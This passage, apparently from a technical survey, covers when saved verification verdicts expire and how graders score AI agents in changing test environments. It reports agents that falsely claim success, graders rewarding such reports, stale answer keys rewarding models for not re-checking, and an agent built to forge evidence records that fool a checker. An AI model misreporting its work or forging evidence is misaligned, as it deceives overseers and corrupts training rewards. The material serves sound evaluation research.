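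The recovered address, like the result of an as-of query, doesn't show who wrote it. To show that, the log has to go back far enough to include the write at 10:00:20, and that entry has to name the agent as the writer.

The second step often reveals a missing entry. If the order shows "7 Church Road" at noon and the newest logged change is to "9 High Street", some later change never reached the log. This test can miss a gap when two missing changes cancel out, which is known as the ABA problem, because the values still match. If each entry includes a version number, a jump from version 18 to version 21 shows that two changes are missing, even when the addresses match.

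Even an incomplete log helps a good deal. Suppose, with the same invented rates, that each change has an independent 95% chance of reaching the log. If the log contains no changes to the order over 24 hours, the claim is about 98% likely to be true after a pass at the end of that time, and about 18% likely after a fail. Without the log, the figures were 84% and 79%. Real gaps are seldom independent, though. A program that writes straight to the database will bypass the log every time it runs, so an overseer who assumes the gaps are random will be too confident.

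Sometimes nobody can recover the entry that matters. *EA-Graph* (2026), a system that stores what coding agents have verified, marks a claim "unprovable" when something it depends on has changed and the new content is unavailable. The verdict is final because a low score could lead the agent to keep trying or act on a guess. The system separately records what should happen to the work itself, because agents may otherwise delete working code just to express doubt. Likewise, an overseer who can't reconstruct the ten o'clock address should leave order 4471 alone rather than change it to match the report.

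## When an earlier verification stops being valid

An overseer can check a claim promptly and still mislead someone who relies on the result later. Suppose the overseer of order 4471 approves the address at noon and saves the verdict. The warehouse's program reads the verdict before printing the label, and another agent may read it on Thursday to answer a customer's question. Neither repeats the check, so someone has to decide in advance when the verdict expires.

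A verdict can expire after a fixed time, when the checked content changes, or when a measured value has had long enough to cross its limit. The best expiry rule depends on what the verdict is about.

### Expiry after a fixed time

Websites prove their identity with certificates, which a company issues after checking who controls the site's name. Until March 2026, issuers could reuse a check for up to 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces this limit in stages to 10 days by March 2029. Issuers and browser makers approved it by 29 votes to 0, with 5 abstentions.

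The reasoning behind expiry dates for website certificates applies to any saved verdict. A certificate is normally correct when issued, but the chance that it has become wrong grows with time. Browsers could instead check whether the issuer has withdrawn it, but the services that report withdrawals are sometimes slow or unreachable, and issuers don't always withdraw bad certificates by the deadline. An expiry date limits how long an outdated certificate is accepted, even if nobody reports the change.

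The disadvantage of a fixed period is that it doesn't depend on whether anything has changed. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) measured how much this matters for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to find and call outside tools. The protocol's official registry lists servers that offer these tools, each with a description of at most 100 characters. Bharti followed the registry for 89 days, as it grew from about 3,500 servers to 19,000.

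Bharti also runs a commercial scanner in which a language model judges each description once. The scanner saves the verdict with an expiry date and a hash of the text. On 28 July 2026 it held 18,543 live verdicts, and 747 of them (4%) were about text the registry no longer published. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date, so relying on the dates alone would have left 734 outdated verdicts in use.

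A shorter period would have caught more of them, but it would have required many more checks, mostly of descriptions that had not changed. About 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days, so with a 30-day expiry on every verdict, the scanner would re-read about 97 unchanged descriptions for every 3 that had changed. Re-reading the whole registry once a week would take about 2,700 checks a day, although only about 39 descriptions change daily.

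No single period suits every server, either. Three-quarters of the registry's entries never changed during the study, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. After 30 days, only 12% had changed, because the same entries kept changing. If every entry had been equally likely to change, the figure would have been 36%. A shop that used one average rate for all its orders in the two-state model described earlier would also be wrongly assuming that every order was equally likely to change.

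Bharti also tested re-checking the most changeable servers first. Re-checking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. It would have caught only about 10% of all the servers whose descriptions changed, because roughly half of them had joined the registry after Bharti drew up the ranking. Few known servers had changed their descriptions before, so the ranking was little help beyond those few.

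### Verdicts that were out of date when made

In 368 of the 747 cases, the publisher changed the text after the scanner judged it. The other 379 verdicts were already stale when the scanner made them, because it was reading an outdated copy of the registry. Each of these verdicts is dated after the last day the registry published the text.

Suppose a scanner copies a description on the 1st, the publisher rewrites the description on the 3rd, and the scanner judges its old copy on the 5th. The verdict is dated the 5th and its expiry period starts then, although the text it judged has been out of date for two days. The period should start when the scanner copies the text. Shraga and colleagues, whose work on late approvals was discussed earlier, also count an approval's age from the observation rather than the verdict.

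Bharti has since changed the scanner so that it no longer issues verdicts from a copy more than 24 hours old. The scanner also compares hashes whenever somebody looks up a verdict, and labels the verdict stale if they differ. A failing verdict still shows as failing, which is sensible because a publisher could otherwise clear a bad result by changing one word.

Comparing hashes can produce false alarms. Bharti first counted 781 stale verdicts, but 34 of them were mistakes, because the scanner had removed spaces from the ends of each description before hashing it and the re-check had not. Outsiders cannot recompute these figures because Bharti has not released the scanner's records. Other scanners may have a different split between the two causes.

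### What the hash should cover

A verdict tied to a hash of the checked content expires when that content changes, regardless of how much time has passed. The version tokens that protect a write work the same way for a single record. But a hash can't detect changes in anything it doesn't cover.

A hash of a tool's description in the registry can miss changes in the tool's behavior, because the description can stay the same when the behavior changes. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the registry also keeps no versions of the tools' own definitions. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 published tools over eleven weeks. The responses from seven tools changed, even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers of the software they installed.

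For software tests, the difficulty is deciding how much code to hash. If module A uses module B, a change to B can break A's tests, and a hash of A alone would miss it. But a hash of the whole project would expire every verdict whenever someone edited an unrelated page of documentation. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) hashes A together with everything it depends on, directly or through other modules, and proves that the verdict then expires if and only if something in that set changes.

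They tested this by picking four modules at random to count as edited, 100 times for each project. These are three of the five public projects they used:

| Project | Modules | Verdicts that expire when the hash includes dependencies | Necessary expiries missed when the hash covers one module |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 22.7% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 29.3% |

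Hashing the whole project would invalidate every verdict in each case. Hashing only the dependencies saves a lot of re-checking in FastAPI, where hundreds of small modules depend on one package, and much less in Gin. The proof also assumes the tool has found every dependency. Tiwari and colleagues' software finds many of them by searching the code for text patterns, so it can miss a module that the program loads only while running.

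A verdict can still be right after the content it was based on has changed. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) describes a design for testing phone apps in which a new version of the app makes saved evidence "suspect". The software then looks for the same markers on the current screen, with at most two retries, and labels the evidence "stale" only if it can't find them. It doesn't re-check any step that would change something, so the evidence for that step stays suspect.

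### Unaffected, affected or unprovable

A file can contain many unrelated values, so *EA-Graph*, the memory for coding agents, ties each claim to a hash of the exact value or piece of logic the agent checked it against. Suppose a file holds a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80, and an agent has verified a claim about the function that calculates the ordinary price, which uses only the base rate. If somebody changes the VIP rate, that claim stays valid.

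In tests on generated projects, each with 96 behaviours (things the program should do), flagging behaviours by file after an update would have marked about 88 as doubtful, when only about 17 were affected. An overseer who received 88 warnings would probably stop reading them.

*EA-Graph* also records the strength of the evidence (unknown, partial or proven) separately from its freshness (fresh or stale). Even a careful check of January's rate is no evidence about a rate that somebody changed in February. A single confidence score would combine strength and freshness, so a thorough but outdated check might outrank a quick check of the current value. *EA-Graph* does not use a stale claim, however strong its evidence.

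After an update, each earlier claim gets one of three answers:

- **Unaffected:** everything the behaviour uses is the same as before.
- **Affected:** something it uses has changed, and the new content is available, so the agent can check again.
- **Unprovable:** something it uses has changed, but the new content is missing.

If an update replaces the VIP rate but the supplier leaves out the new figure, the claim about VIP prices is unprovable. The agent keeps the last verified rate, 0.80, and reports that it can no longer confirm that rate. Similarly, suppose the overseer of a shop has confirmed that a courier delivers to Mill Lane, and the courier then announces a new list of streets but doesn't send it. The overseer has no reason to call the earlier verdict false, but can't make it valid again by re-reading the old list.

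An unprovable claim differs from one that merely lacks evidence so far, because the agent has nothing further to supply. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system in which agents attach signed log records to the claims they send one another. The system marks a claim without adequate records as "unproven", which the sender can often remedy by supplying them. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the system marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

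In *EA-Graph*'s experiment, the researchers gave agents an updated reference without its earlier versions and withheld three definitions. Each agent classified all 96 behaviours. Some agents had the hashed claims, some had ordinary notes of where each behaviour had been checked, and some had no record. The researchers scored each agent by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of doubtful claims the agent found with the share of its warnings that were right.

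| Record from the earlier check | Claude Haiku 4.5, median F1 | Claude Sonnet 5, median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tied to hashes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary notes | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| None | 0.286 | 1.000 |

For Haiku, the smaller model, the hashed claims gave the best score in all seven projects, while the notes didn't improve its score. The notes recorded that somebody had checked a behaviour but not its value at the time, so Haiku couldn't tell what had changed. Sonnet usually worked out the old values by comparing the new reference with the code it maintained, which somebody had verified against the old reference. This would probably be harder in a large real project. Sonnet's scores were so high without hashes that the experiment couldn't show whether hashes helped it.

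The wording of the task also affected scores. In an earlier version, the researchers asked which behaviours were affected by a change in "something they depend on", and many agents judged this by file. Telling them to judge by the specific values and logic each behaviour used raised the median score with hashed claims from 0.67 to 1.000.

A correct list of doubtful claims doesn't ensure that the agent uses it well. In one project, Haiku received the correct list but convinced itself that most of it was wrong, and reported only 22% of the doubtful behaviours. In another, it classified every behaviour correctly and then rewrote a data file so badly that the number of passing tests fell from 520 to 0. The hashes also have to cover every value a behaviour uses. If a value is missing from the record, a change to it raises no warning, and the outdated claim looks the same as a valid one.

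### Expiry when a value could have crossed its limit

A hash works poorly for measurements such as the share of messages a network loses. That share changes constantly, so a verdict tied to its exact value would expire almost at once, even if the loss stayed well within the limit. Shraga and colleagues instead estimate how long the value would take to reach the limit.

Let z be the measured value, θ the limit it must not exceed, and v the average size of its recent changes per step. The verdict lasts for

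δ = (θ − z) / v

steps, rounded down. If the limit is 0.10, the value is 0.06 and recent changes average 0.01 per step, the verdict lasts (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.01 = 4 steps. An approved action that reaches the system three steps after the measurement goes ahead. If it arrives eight steps after, the system does something safer instead, such as keeping its present settings. The rule also sets a maximum lifetime, because a value that had barely moved would otherwise get an almost endless one.

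The researchers tried this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, including a wireless network, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults and a program that hands out computing jobs. They first measured how often a verdict goes out of date. An exact checker judged whether each action the system proposed was allowed at that moment, then judged it again under the conditions eight steps later. The two verdicts differed in 5.3% of cases in the job system and 48.4% in the wireless network.

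Those figures include both actions that became acceptable and actions that stopped being acceptable. In the wireless network, the share was already near 48% after one step, so approving actions slightly faster would have helped very little.

The more worrying cases are approvals that were correct when given but wrong by the time they were used. Without an expiry rule, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals had become wrong after eight steps, depending on the system. With the rule, between 0% and 1.8% of those it let through had become wrong.

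The rule fails when the value jumps suddenly, because v describes only recent changes. If the value could never move by more than b in one step, it would move by at most Kb in K steps, so a verdict would stay valid for K steps as long as Kb was no larger than the distance to the limit. Control engineers have long used guarantees of this type. *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control* (2010) describes controllers that use each measurement to calculate how soon they must take the next one. Shraga and colleagues don't know b for their systems, so they use the average recent change, which can be much smaller than b.

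In the example above, the value could jump from 0.06 to 0.11 in one step, putting it over the limit while the approval still had three steps left. The average change would rise only from 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.014, because the newest change has a weight of 0.1. The problem is worse after a long period of small changes, because the approval then lasts longer.

The rule also blocks some actions that would have been fine. The low expiry rates don't reveal how many, because they count only the approvals that got through, and a rule that blocked nearly everything could score 0% as well. The researchers compared overall performance in the wireless network, where a score closer to zero is better:

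| Rule in the wireless network | Approvals that expired before use | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 24.0% | −960 |
| Distance to the limit and recent change | 0.0% | −960 |
| Distance to the limit only | 0.0% | −1,050 |

A fixed deadline for every approval lowered the score to −1,200. Using both measurements removed the expired approvals without reducing average performance, but the researchers measured the effect on performance in only one system. The approvals came from their exact checker, so an AI model's mistaken approvals would be an additional problem. The effect on performance in other systems depends on what happens when the rule blocks an action, because keeping the present settings is harmless in some systems and dangerous in others.

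### Choosing a rule for three verdicts

| Verdict | After a fixed time | When the content changes | When a value could cross its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Order 4471 ships to 12 Mill Lane" | Misses an early edit | Works well | Doesn't apply |
| "The tests pass" | Misses an early edit, and expires good results | Works well if the hash covers the dependencies | Seldom applies |
| "The service is healthy" | Needed, with a short period | Catches changes to settings | Catches gradual decline |

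The approval for order 4471 should expire when the order's version changes. The earlier arrangement works this way, since the warehouse prints the label only if the order is still at the approved version. If the approval lasted an hour instead, it would still be in force after the customer had changed the address.

Some facts about the order, unlike the address, have a measurable distance from the point where a check stops being valid. If the shop has 40 of the water bottles the customer ordered and sells 5 an hour, a check that found the bottle in stock should stay valid for about eight hours. If a caterer ordered all 40 at once, the check would suddenly stop being valid.

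A passing test result should stop counting as verification when the code changes. Ghosh sent 712 false messages through PCM, which accepted 10. All ten relied on evidence that had been true but was now out of date. Five cited a passing test run even though somebody had since changed the code and the tests had then failed. The other five cited a version of a file that somebody had since overwritten.

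A receiver that knows when the code last changed can refuse any older evidence. Ghosh also suggests an age limit, counted from the oldest record in the evidence because a sender can always attach newer ones. For a later version of PCM, he proposes recording exactly which version of the code the tests ran on, so the receiver can compare it with the version it is about to use.

A passing test result from last year can still be good evidence about code that nobody has changed since. The exceptions are tests that depend on something outside the code, such as today's date or another company's website. Letting their results expire after a generous period, perhaps a few weeks, is a reasonable precaution.

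"The service is healthy" is the hardest of the three claims to check, because no single text or number shows that a service is healthy. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests a partial answer on computer networks. Its software keeps a counter that goes up whenever an agent changes any device's settings, and evidence from before the latest change expires. In nine trials, the researchers caused a fault after collecting good evidence. A checker that looked only at the evidence's content accepted the outdated evidence all nine times, while the software with the counter rejected it every time.

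Two AI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, also judged the evidence. Each read 24 sets with visible defects, six of which contained an outdated snapshot, and accepted all 24. A simple program written to look for those defects rejected every set. Stronger models might do better, but comparing two counters requires only ordinary code.

The counter misses changes that people make without going through the software, and a service can also fail when nobody has changed its settings. Some of these failures are gradual. If a disk is 80% full, fills by one percentage point an hour and causes trouble at 95%, a verdict about disk space can last 15 hours. A crash may not be preceded by a change in any measurement, so a verdict on the service also needs a short fixed lifetime. A shop that could tolerate five minutes of failed orders might re-check every five minutes, and let the verdict expire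 sooner if somebody changes the settings or the disk starts to fill faster.

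## Grading agents in test environments that change

A test grader is an overseer whose verdicts become scores, which developers use to compare and train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the training software makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Reading order 4471 at the wrong moment makes an overseer misjudge one report, but the same fault in a grader can lead it to misjudge thousands of attempts that the model then learns from.

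Suppose a training task asks an agent to refund as much as the shop's rules allow, and the limit falls from $50 to $30 while the agent is working. If the grader's answer key still has the old limit, an agent that re-checks and refunds $30 gets no reward, while one that relies on its earlier reading and refunds $50 gets full reward. Training with that grader would teach the model not to re-check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger: a language model used as a grader may reward convincing but false reports of success if it accepts an agent's claims without checking them. Such reports were common among the failed customer-service runs described earlier.

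A grader can deal with change by inspecting the final state, comparing the agent's actions with a reference, fetching an up-to-date answer, or relying on a test designer who makes the change deliberately and works out the right result.

### Inspecting the final state

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might pass this run. ThinkingBox instead computes a hash of the whole database after the run and compares it with the hash of the correct result, in which the booking contains the request and the support ticket is closed.

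The benchmark has 507 tasks set in five invented businesses: a shop, a travel company, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each model 20 times on every task. These are four of the results:

| Model | Share of all runs that passed | Share of tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
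| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The first two models look almost equal on a single run, but Opus 5 is far more consistent. The second column is informative only because every run starts from the same records and has its own copy of the tools. If changes from one run could carry over to the next, a model might fail its twelfth attempt because of something it did in its eleventh.

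Li and colleagues sorted each model's failed runs by their main fault. In 10.3% of failed runs on average, a valid tool call changed the database but the result was not what the task required, for instance because the agent had updated the wrong record. This share was 27.8% for o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, and 2.0% for Opus 5. In some runs with this fault, the agent still reported success. A grader that checked only whether the tool calls had worked would have missed the fault. In another 79.9% of failed runs on average, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

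The main advantage of grading the final state is that the agent can reach it by any route. Microsoft contrasts this with a test that requires four tool calls in a set order, starting with the booking and then the customer's profile. An agent that looked at the support ticket first, or skipped the profile because it didn't need it, would fail that test even if it did the job correctly.

The main disadvantage is that the grader can misjudge the agent if anyone else can change the records. ThinkingBox and *τ-bench* avoid this by letting only the agent use the tools. If the test also had a hotel clerk who could add or remove the request, the grader could credit the agent with the clerk's work or blame it for the clerk's edit, as the overseer of order 4471 did. The hash also covers the whole database, so a perfect run would fail if the clerk corrected another guest's phone number.

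The grader could avoid that last problem by checking only the booking and the ticket. But it would then miss any harm the agent did elsewhere, such as cancelling another guest's room, which ThinkingBox is meant to catch. In a busy test environment, the grader would therefore also need a log of who made each change.

The final state can work well as a reward when nobody else is acting on the system. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on ThinkingBox's pass-or-fail verdicts, and its share of successful runs rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. The software must still separate the agent's mistakes from infrastructure failures, because scoring a server crash as zero during training would discourage whatever the agent was doing at the time. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documents an adapter, currently for evaluation only, that reports infrastructure failures separately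 and never counts them against the agent.

### Comparing the agent's actions with a reference

Sometimes the final state is right but the agent acted at the wrong time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent messages colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. An agent that orders the cab immediately can end up with the same booking as one that waits.

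Gaia2 places agents in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, such as email, calendar and cabs. The clock keeps running while the model thinks, and messages from other people can arrive while it works. In one task, the agent has arranged for the user to view a property with a friend, and must update the calendar if the friend suggests a different time. The right action therefore depends on what happens after the agent starts work.

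For each scenario, a person writes a minimal set of correct writes and states which of them depend on one another or on outside events. The verifier compares the agent's writes with this reference in four ways:

- **Content:** the agent must use the same writing tools the same number of times. Details such as record identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of an email.
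- **Order:** an action must come after anything it depends on. Independent actions can come in any order.
- **Timing:** an action with a set time must fall within a permitted window.
- **Completeness:** the agent must have made every write in the reference.

This method doesn't penalize the agent for reading, so it avoids much of the rigidity Microsoft objects to. Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs, and its agreement with the labels was 0.98, compared with 0.72 for a language model judging the runs without these rules. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that were correct, was 0.99 for the verifier and 0.53 for the language model.

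This method works well in the hotel clerk example. If the agent fails to add the quiet-room request and the clerk adds it later, that write is still missing from the agent's list. If the agent adds the request and the clerk later removes it, the write is still on the list. The clerk's edits affect the grade only if they change what the agent should have done.

A reference can leave out legitimate ways of doing a job. An agent that entered a delivery address as "12 Mill Road", noticed the mistake and corrected it to "12 Mill Lane" would have made two writes where the reference had one, although the parcel would still go to the right place. Employers would differ on whether to penalise the first write. People also have to write and check a reference for each scenario, which is a lot of work for a large benchmark.

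The list of actions also has to show completed changes, because a request such as the one for order 4471 can fail after the agent sends it. In a real shop, the list should come from the database's log of committed writes or from receipts that confirm each write.

Sanayei and colleagues built a verifier, SAURON, that uses both the final state and the record of actions. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to track a month's spending and update a report. The saved report gives a plausible-looking Amazon total of $1,147, but the record of actions shows that the assistant retrieved account data totaling $1,832.48. Looking up the account was the right action and the report exists, so a grader has to compare the report with the retrieved data to find the error.

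The SAURON evaluation used 100 runs with 2,586 requirements that people had marked as met or unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, SAURON's F1 score for finding unmet requirements was 0.96. The two best verifiers that inspected the state but not the actions each scored 0.92, and one that read only the agent's response scored 0.65. On requirements about how the agent worked, SAURON scored 0.97, a wider lead over the two state-inspecting verifiers, which scored 0.90 and 0.88. Another verifier had access to both the state and the actions but scored only 0.52 overall, so access to both does not guarantee accurate grading.

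SAURON checks each claim against its source before using it in a verdict, which probably explains much of its advantage. But if it runs out of budget before deciding whether a requirement is met, it marks the requirement as unmet, so an agent in training could lose reward because the grader didn't finish. The "inconclusive" verdict described earlier, with no reward either way, would be safer.

### Fetching a fresh answer

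Neither an expected database nor a list of writes helps much when the task is to find out something that keeps changing, such as the price of a flight. A key written last month will be wrong. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Universe*, ran 231 tasks on real services, including Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance, and wrote 84 small grading programs for them:

| Type of grading program | Number | What it checks |
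|---|---|---|
| Format | 4 | Whether the answer has the required layout |
| Static | 32 | Answers that don't change, such as a past share price |
| Dynamic | 48 | Answers that do change, such as the weather or the number of open issues on GitHub |

A dynamic grading program looks up the correct answer when it grades the run, so nobody has to update the answer key and the benchmark can stay in use for years. Luo and colleagues chose this method over grading by a language model partly because a model's knowledge is fixed and can't include current prices.

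A grader that checks an agent's answer against the live system can misgrade it if the system changes between the agent's reading and the grader's. Suppose an agent looks up a flight at 10:00 and reports the listed price of $420. At 10:30 the airline raises the price to $455. A grader that runs at 11:00 fetches $455 and marks the agent wrong, although $420 was correct when the agent looked it up. The same grader would pass an agent that had guessed $455 at 10:00.

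The size of the error depends on how often prices change. Suppose this fare changes at random, on average once every three hours, and never returns to an earlier price. The probability that it is unchanged after t hours is exp(−t/3), which is about 97% after five minutes and 72% after an hour. An agent that always read the price correctly would therefore score about 97% or 72%, depending only on when the grader ran. If a company graded one such model after five minutes and left another in a queue for an hour, the two would appear about 25 percentage points apart.

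A grader can leave less time for the system to change by finding the answer while the agent is still working. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts two agents at the same time. The agent under test gets the user's question and chooses its own tools. A reference agent follows a fixed plan that includes the exact tools to call and the code for extracting the answer. When both have finished, a language model compares their results.

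Experts spent about 120 hours revising the plans for 101 tasks, and people checked each plan's results over at least three runs. In a sample of 30 tasks, the judge's scores for the results agreed closely with human experts' scores. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was above 0.85 for all six models in the sample. The judge's task is fairly easy because it involves comparing two answers to the same question, without having to work out the right one.

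The reference agent and the agent under test may read the same data at different times even if they start together. The plans average 5.4 tool calls, while the agent under test may take up to 30 rounds, so it could look up a price several minutes after the reference agent did. One task is to find every available Airbnb listing near a basketball arena for $150 to $160 a night. If a host raised a price from $158 to $162 between the two readings, both agents could be right and still give different lists. If the harness saved the price page each agent received, along with the time, a grader could recognise this.

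Running two agents is also awkward when the task requires changing the system. If both worked on order 4471, each agent's changes would alter the order for the other, so each would need its own copy.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the timing problem by replaying recorded server responses. An agent first completes each task on live servers while the software records every response. Later agents do the same task using those recordings, so a run in December gets the same prices as one in July. The grader checks whether the agent produced the required effects, such as a particular change or a particular value in a tool's result, rather than checking its final answer.

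The recording contains only the responses to the first agent's requests, so an agent that takes a different but sensible route gets an error and fails the task. Kamiński and colleagues accept this limitation to keep comparisons fair, since live scoring would make a model's result depend on when somebody ran the test. They also re-run the original solutions on the live servers from time to time and flag any task that no longer works.

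People reviewed all 750 of one model's results and agreed with the grader on 74% of them. When the grader passed a run, the reviewers agreed about 95% of the time, so most of its mistakes were in failing runs that should have passed. If its grades were used as a reward, they would seldom encourage bad work but would discourage some good work, probably including original solutions. An answer key based on the reference answers would also have had errors, because the reviewers found only 79% of those answers fully correct.

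### Making the change on purpose

A static test environment can't show whether an agent copes with change, so testers must change the data deliberately and know the right answer afterwards. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) does this with AppWorld, the set of simulated email, payment and shopping apps mentioned earlier.

In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a friend back for dinner and gives the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the payment account for that number, sends the money and saves the account in its memory. Before the user makes the same request again, the number passes to a different contact, and the agent isn't notified. If the agent relies on the saved account, it pays the wrong person.

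AppWorld's own graders compare each result with an answer worked out from the original data. So after the change, they fail an agent that looks up the number again and pays the right person, and they would pass an agent that paid the old account.

Ren and Zhang therefore replaced the graders with ones based on the data as it stood in each version of the test. Their benchmark, StaleWorld, has 787 tasks and 3,608 versions of the apps' databases. They checked the new keys in four ways before testing any agent:

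1. They confirmed that each of the 787 tasks still had a reachable correct answer after the change.
2. They made 1,356 versions with only irrelevant changes and recomputed the answers, which all stayed the same.
3. They recomputed the answers in 678 versions with both relevant and irrelevant changes. In 40 of these, a supposedly irrelevant change to the contacts had interacted with a swapped phone number and altered the correct result, so they used the recomputed answers.
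4. They confirmed that 691 programs for checking an agent's saved notes accepted every note before the change, and that none accepted the outdated target afterwards.

The 40 cases in the third check show why a designer can't assume what a change will do. The designers had made both changes themselves, and relying on assumption would still have given them the wrong key for about 6% of those versions.

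Each agent then did each task six times. In one arm of the experiment the data changed after the third time, and in the other it never changed. The second arm matters because an agent's success rate can rise or fall over six attempts for other reasons. For 700 of the tasks, an agent that reused its saved notes had these success rates:

| | First three attempts | Last three attempts | Difference |
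|---|---|---|---|
| Data changed | 78.4% | 18.4% | −60.0 points |
| Data stayed the same | 78.6% | 83.4% | +4.8 points |

The estimated effect of the change was the first difference minus the second, or −64.8 points. For an agent with no memory, which solved every task from scratch, the estimated effect was −2.8 points.

In 1,260 attempts across the full set of tasks, the agent with notes had found the right answer before the change and then had to answer again after it. It gave the old answer every time. Grading with an answer key written before the change would have counted all of these answers as correct and put this agent far ahead of the one without memory. A developer who used that key for training would have rewarded the behaviour that later sent payments to the wrong people. On tasks that required an action, the agent with notes acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after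 the change, while the agent without memory did so once.

Ren and Zhang also tested an agent that saved the facts behind each note and re-read them before using it. This is much like having a verdict expire when its content changes. After the change, the agent succeeded in 70.6% of attempts, compared with 68.9% for the agent with no memory, and it cost less.

The data in StaleWorld changes only between attempts, so each attempt has one correct answer from start to finish. Grading is harder when the data changes during an attempt, because the grader also has to know what the agent had seen before the change.

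### EnvOS and changes in the middle of a task

EnvOS, the system behind the clinic-booking test described earlier, changes the environment while the agent is working. Kadu and colleagues changed the session's location in every condition and varied only what the agent saw just before confirming the booking. The agent saw either nothing extra, a reminder with a link to the original page, or the same reminder and link plus the current location.

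The insurance test is similar. The agent has to approve the amount claimed minus the deductible (the part the customer pays), up to the policy's limit. The limit changes after the agent has seen it. Before approving the claim, the agent sees either the current policy or no additional information.

| Test and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown | Did the improvement survive correction? |
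|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 | Yes |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 | No improvement was possible |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 | No |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 | Not significant before correction |

The correction is needed because a team that runs many statistical tests will probably find a few impressive results by luck. In the clinic test, there were 13 tasks in which Opus 5 succeeded with the current location and failed with only the reminder, and none in which the opposite happened. If showing the location made no difference, each of those 13 would be like a coin toss, and the probability that all 13 would favour the same side is

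2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.00024.

To correct for the 12 tests in the paper, the researchers used a method that multiplies the smallest probability by 12. This gives 0.0029, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. For Sonnet 5, eight tasks favoured showing the policy and none favoured withholding it, which gives a probability of 0.0078 before correction and 0.078 after.

Sonnet's result passed the test the researchers had preregistered, and they chose the group of 12 only after seeing the insurance results. Eight to nothing is a strong pattern, and the corrected figure is not evidence that the display doesn't help Sonnet. The reminder's effect in the clinic test is much less certain because it rests on two tasks.

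The agents' actions help explain the scores. Only 1 of the 16 clinic runs with a reminder followed the link. In the insurance test with nothing extra shown, Opus 5 looked up the policy again in all ten runs, while Sonnet 5 did so in one and used the old limit in nine. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, and the clinic instructions had no such hint. Opus may therefore have done better on insurance because of the wording rather than because it understands insurance better than clinics.

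### Telling an agent's failure from a test's failure

If a clinic booking has the old location, the obvious conclusion is that the agent failed to notice the change. But the software might have made the change before the agent ever saw the old location, or the promised reminder might never have reached the model. Kadu and colleagues check for such faults before they blame the agent:

1. Before any model runs, a script that follows the correct steps must be able to finish the task, and scripts with deliberate weaknesses must fail where the designers expect.
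2. The software confirms that the change happens once, after the website has served the old value, and affects only the intended record.
3. After each run, a program checks the saved evidence to see whether the change happened at the right time and whether the model received the screens it was supposed to get.
4. Only if the run passes that check does the grader look at the booking or approval the agent submitted.

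A run that fails the third step is invalid, and the researchers can replace it from a small reserve they set in advance. A run in which the agent uses up its allowed actions (48 in the clinic test) counts as a failure. Without a fixed rule, a team could call inconvenient failures "invalid" and rerun them until the results improved.

The third step distinguishes a page that the website served from a screen that the model received. Neither proves that the model understood the content. In the clinic test, a second program recomputed the results from the saved evidence. Its results matched the grader's on all 51 runs it covered, but it couldn't recheck whether the appointments fitted the user's calendar. The same team wrote the grader and the second program, so both may contain some of the same mistaken assumptions.

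To test the checks, the researchers gave a separate AI agent, running on Google's Gemini, the rules and copies of saved runs and had it create corrupted records. One way is to alter the times so that the change appears to come before the agent saw the old value. The final booking would look the same, so a grader that checked only the booking would miss the corruption.

| | EnvOS | Simple log checks |
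|---|---|---|
| Corrupted records caught, out of 39 | 25 | 4 |
| Corrupted records accepted as clean, out of 39 | 12 | 30 |

EnvOS also wrongly rejected 3 of 16 valid records, more than the simple checks did. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected verdicts but kept the original scores.

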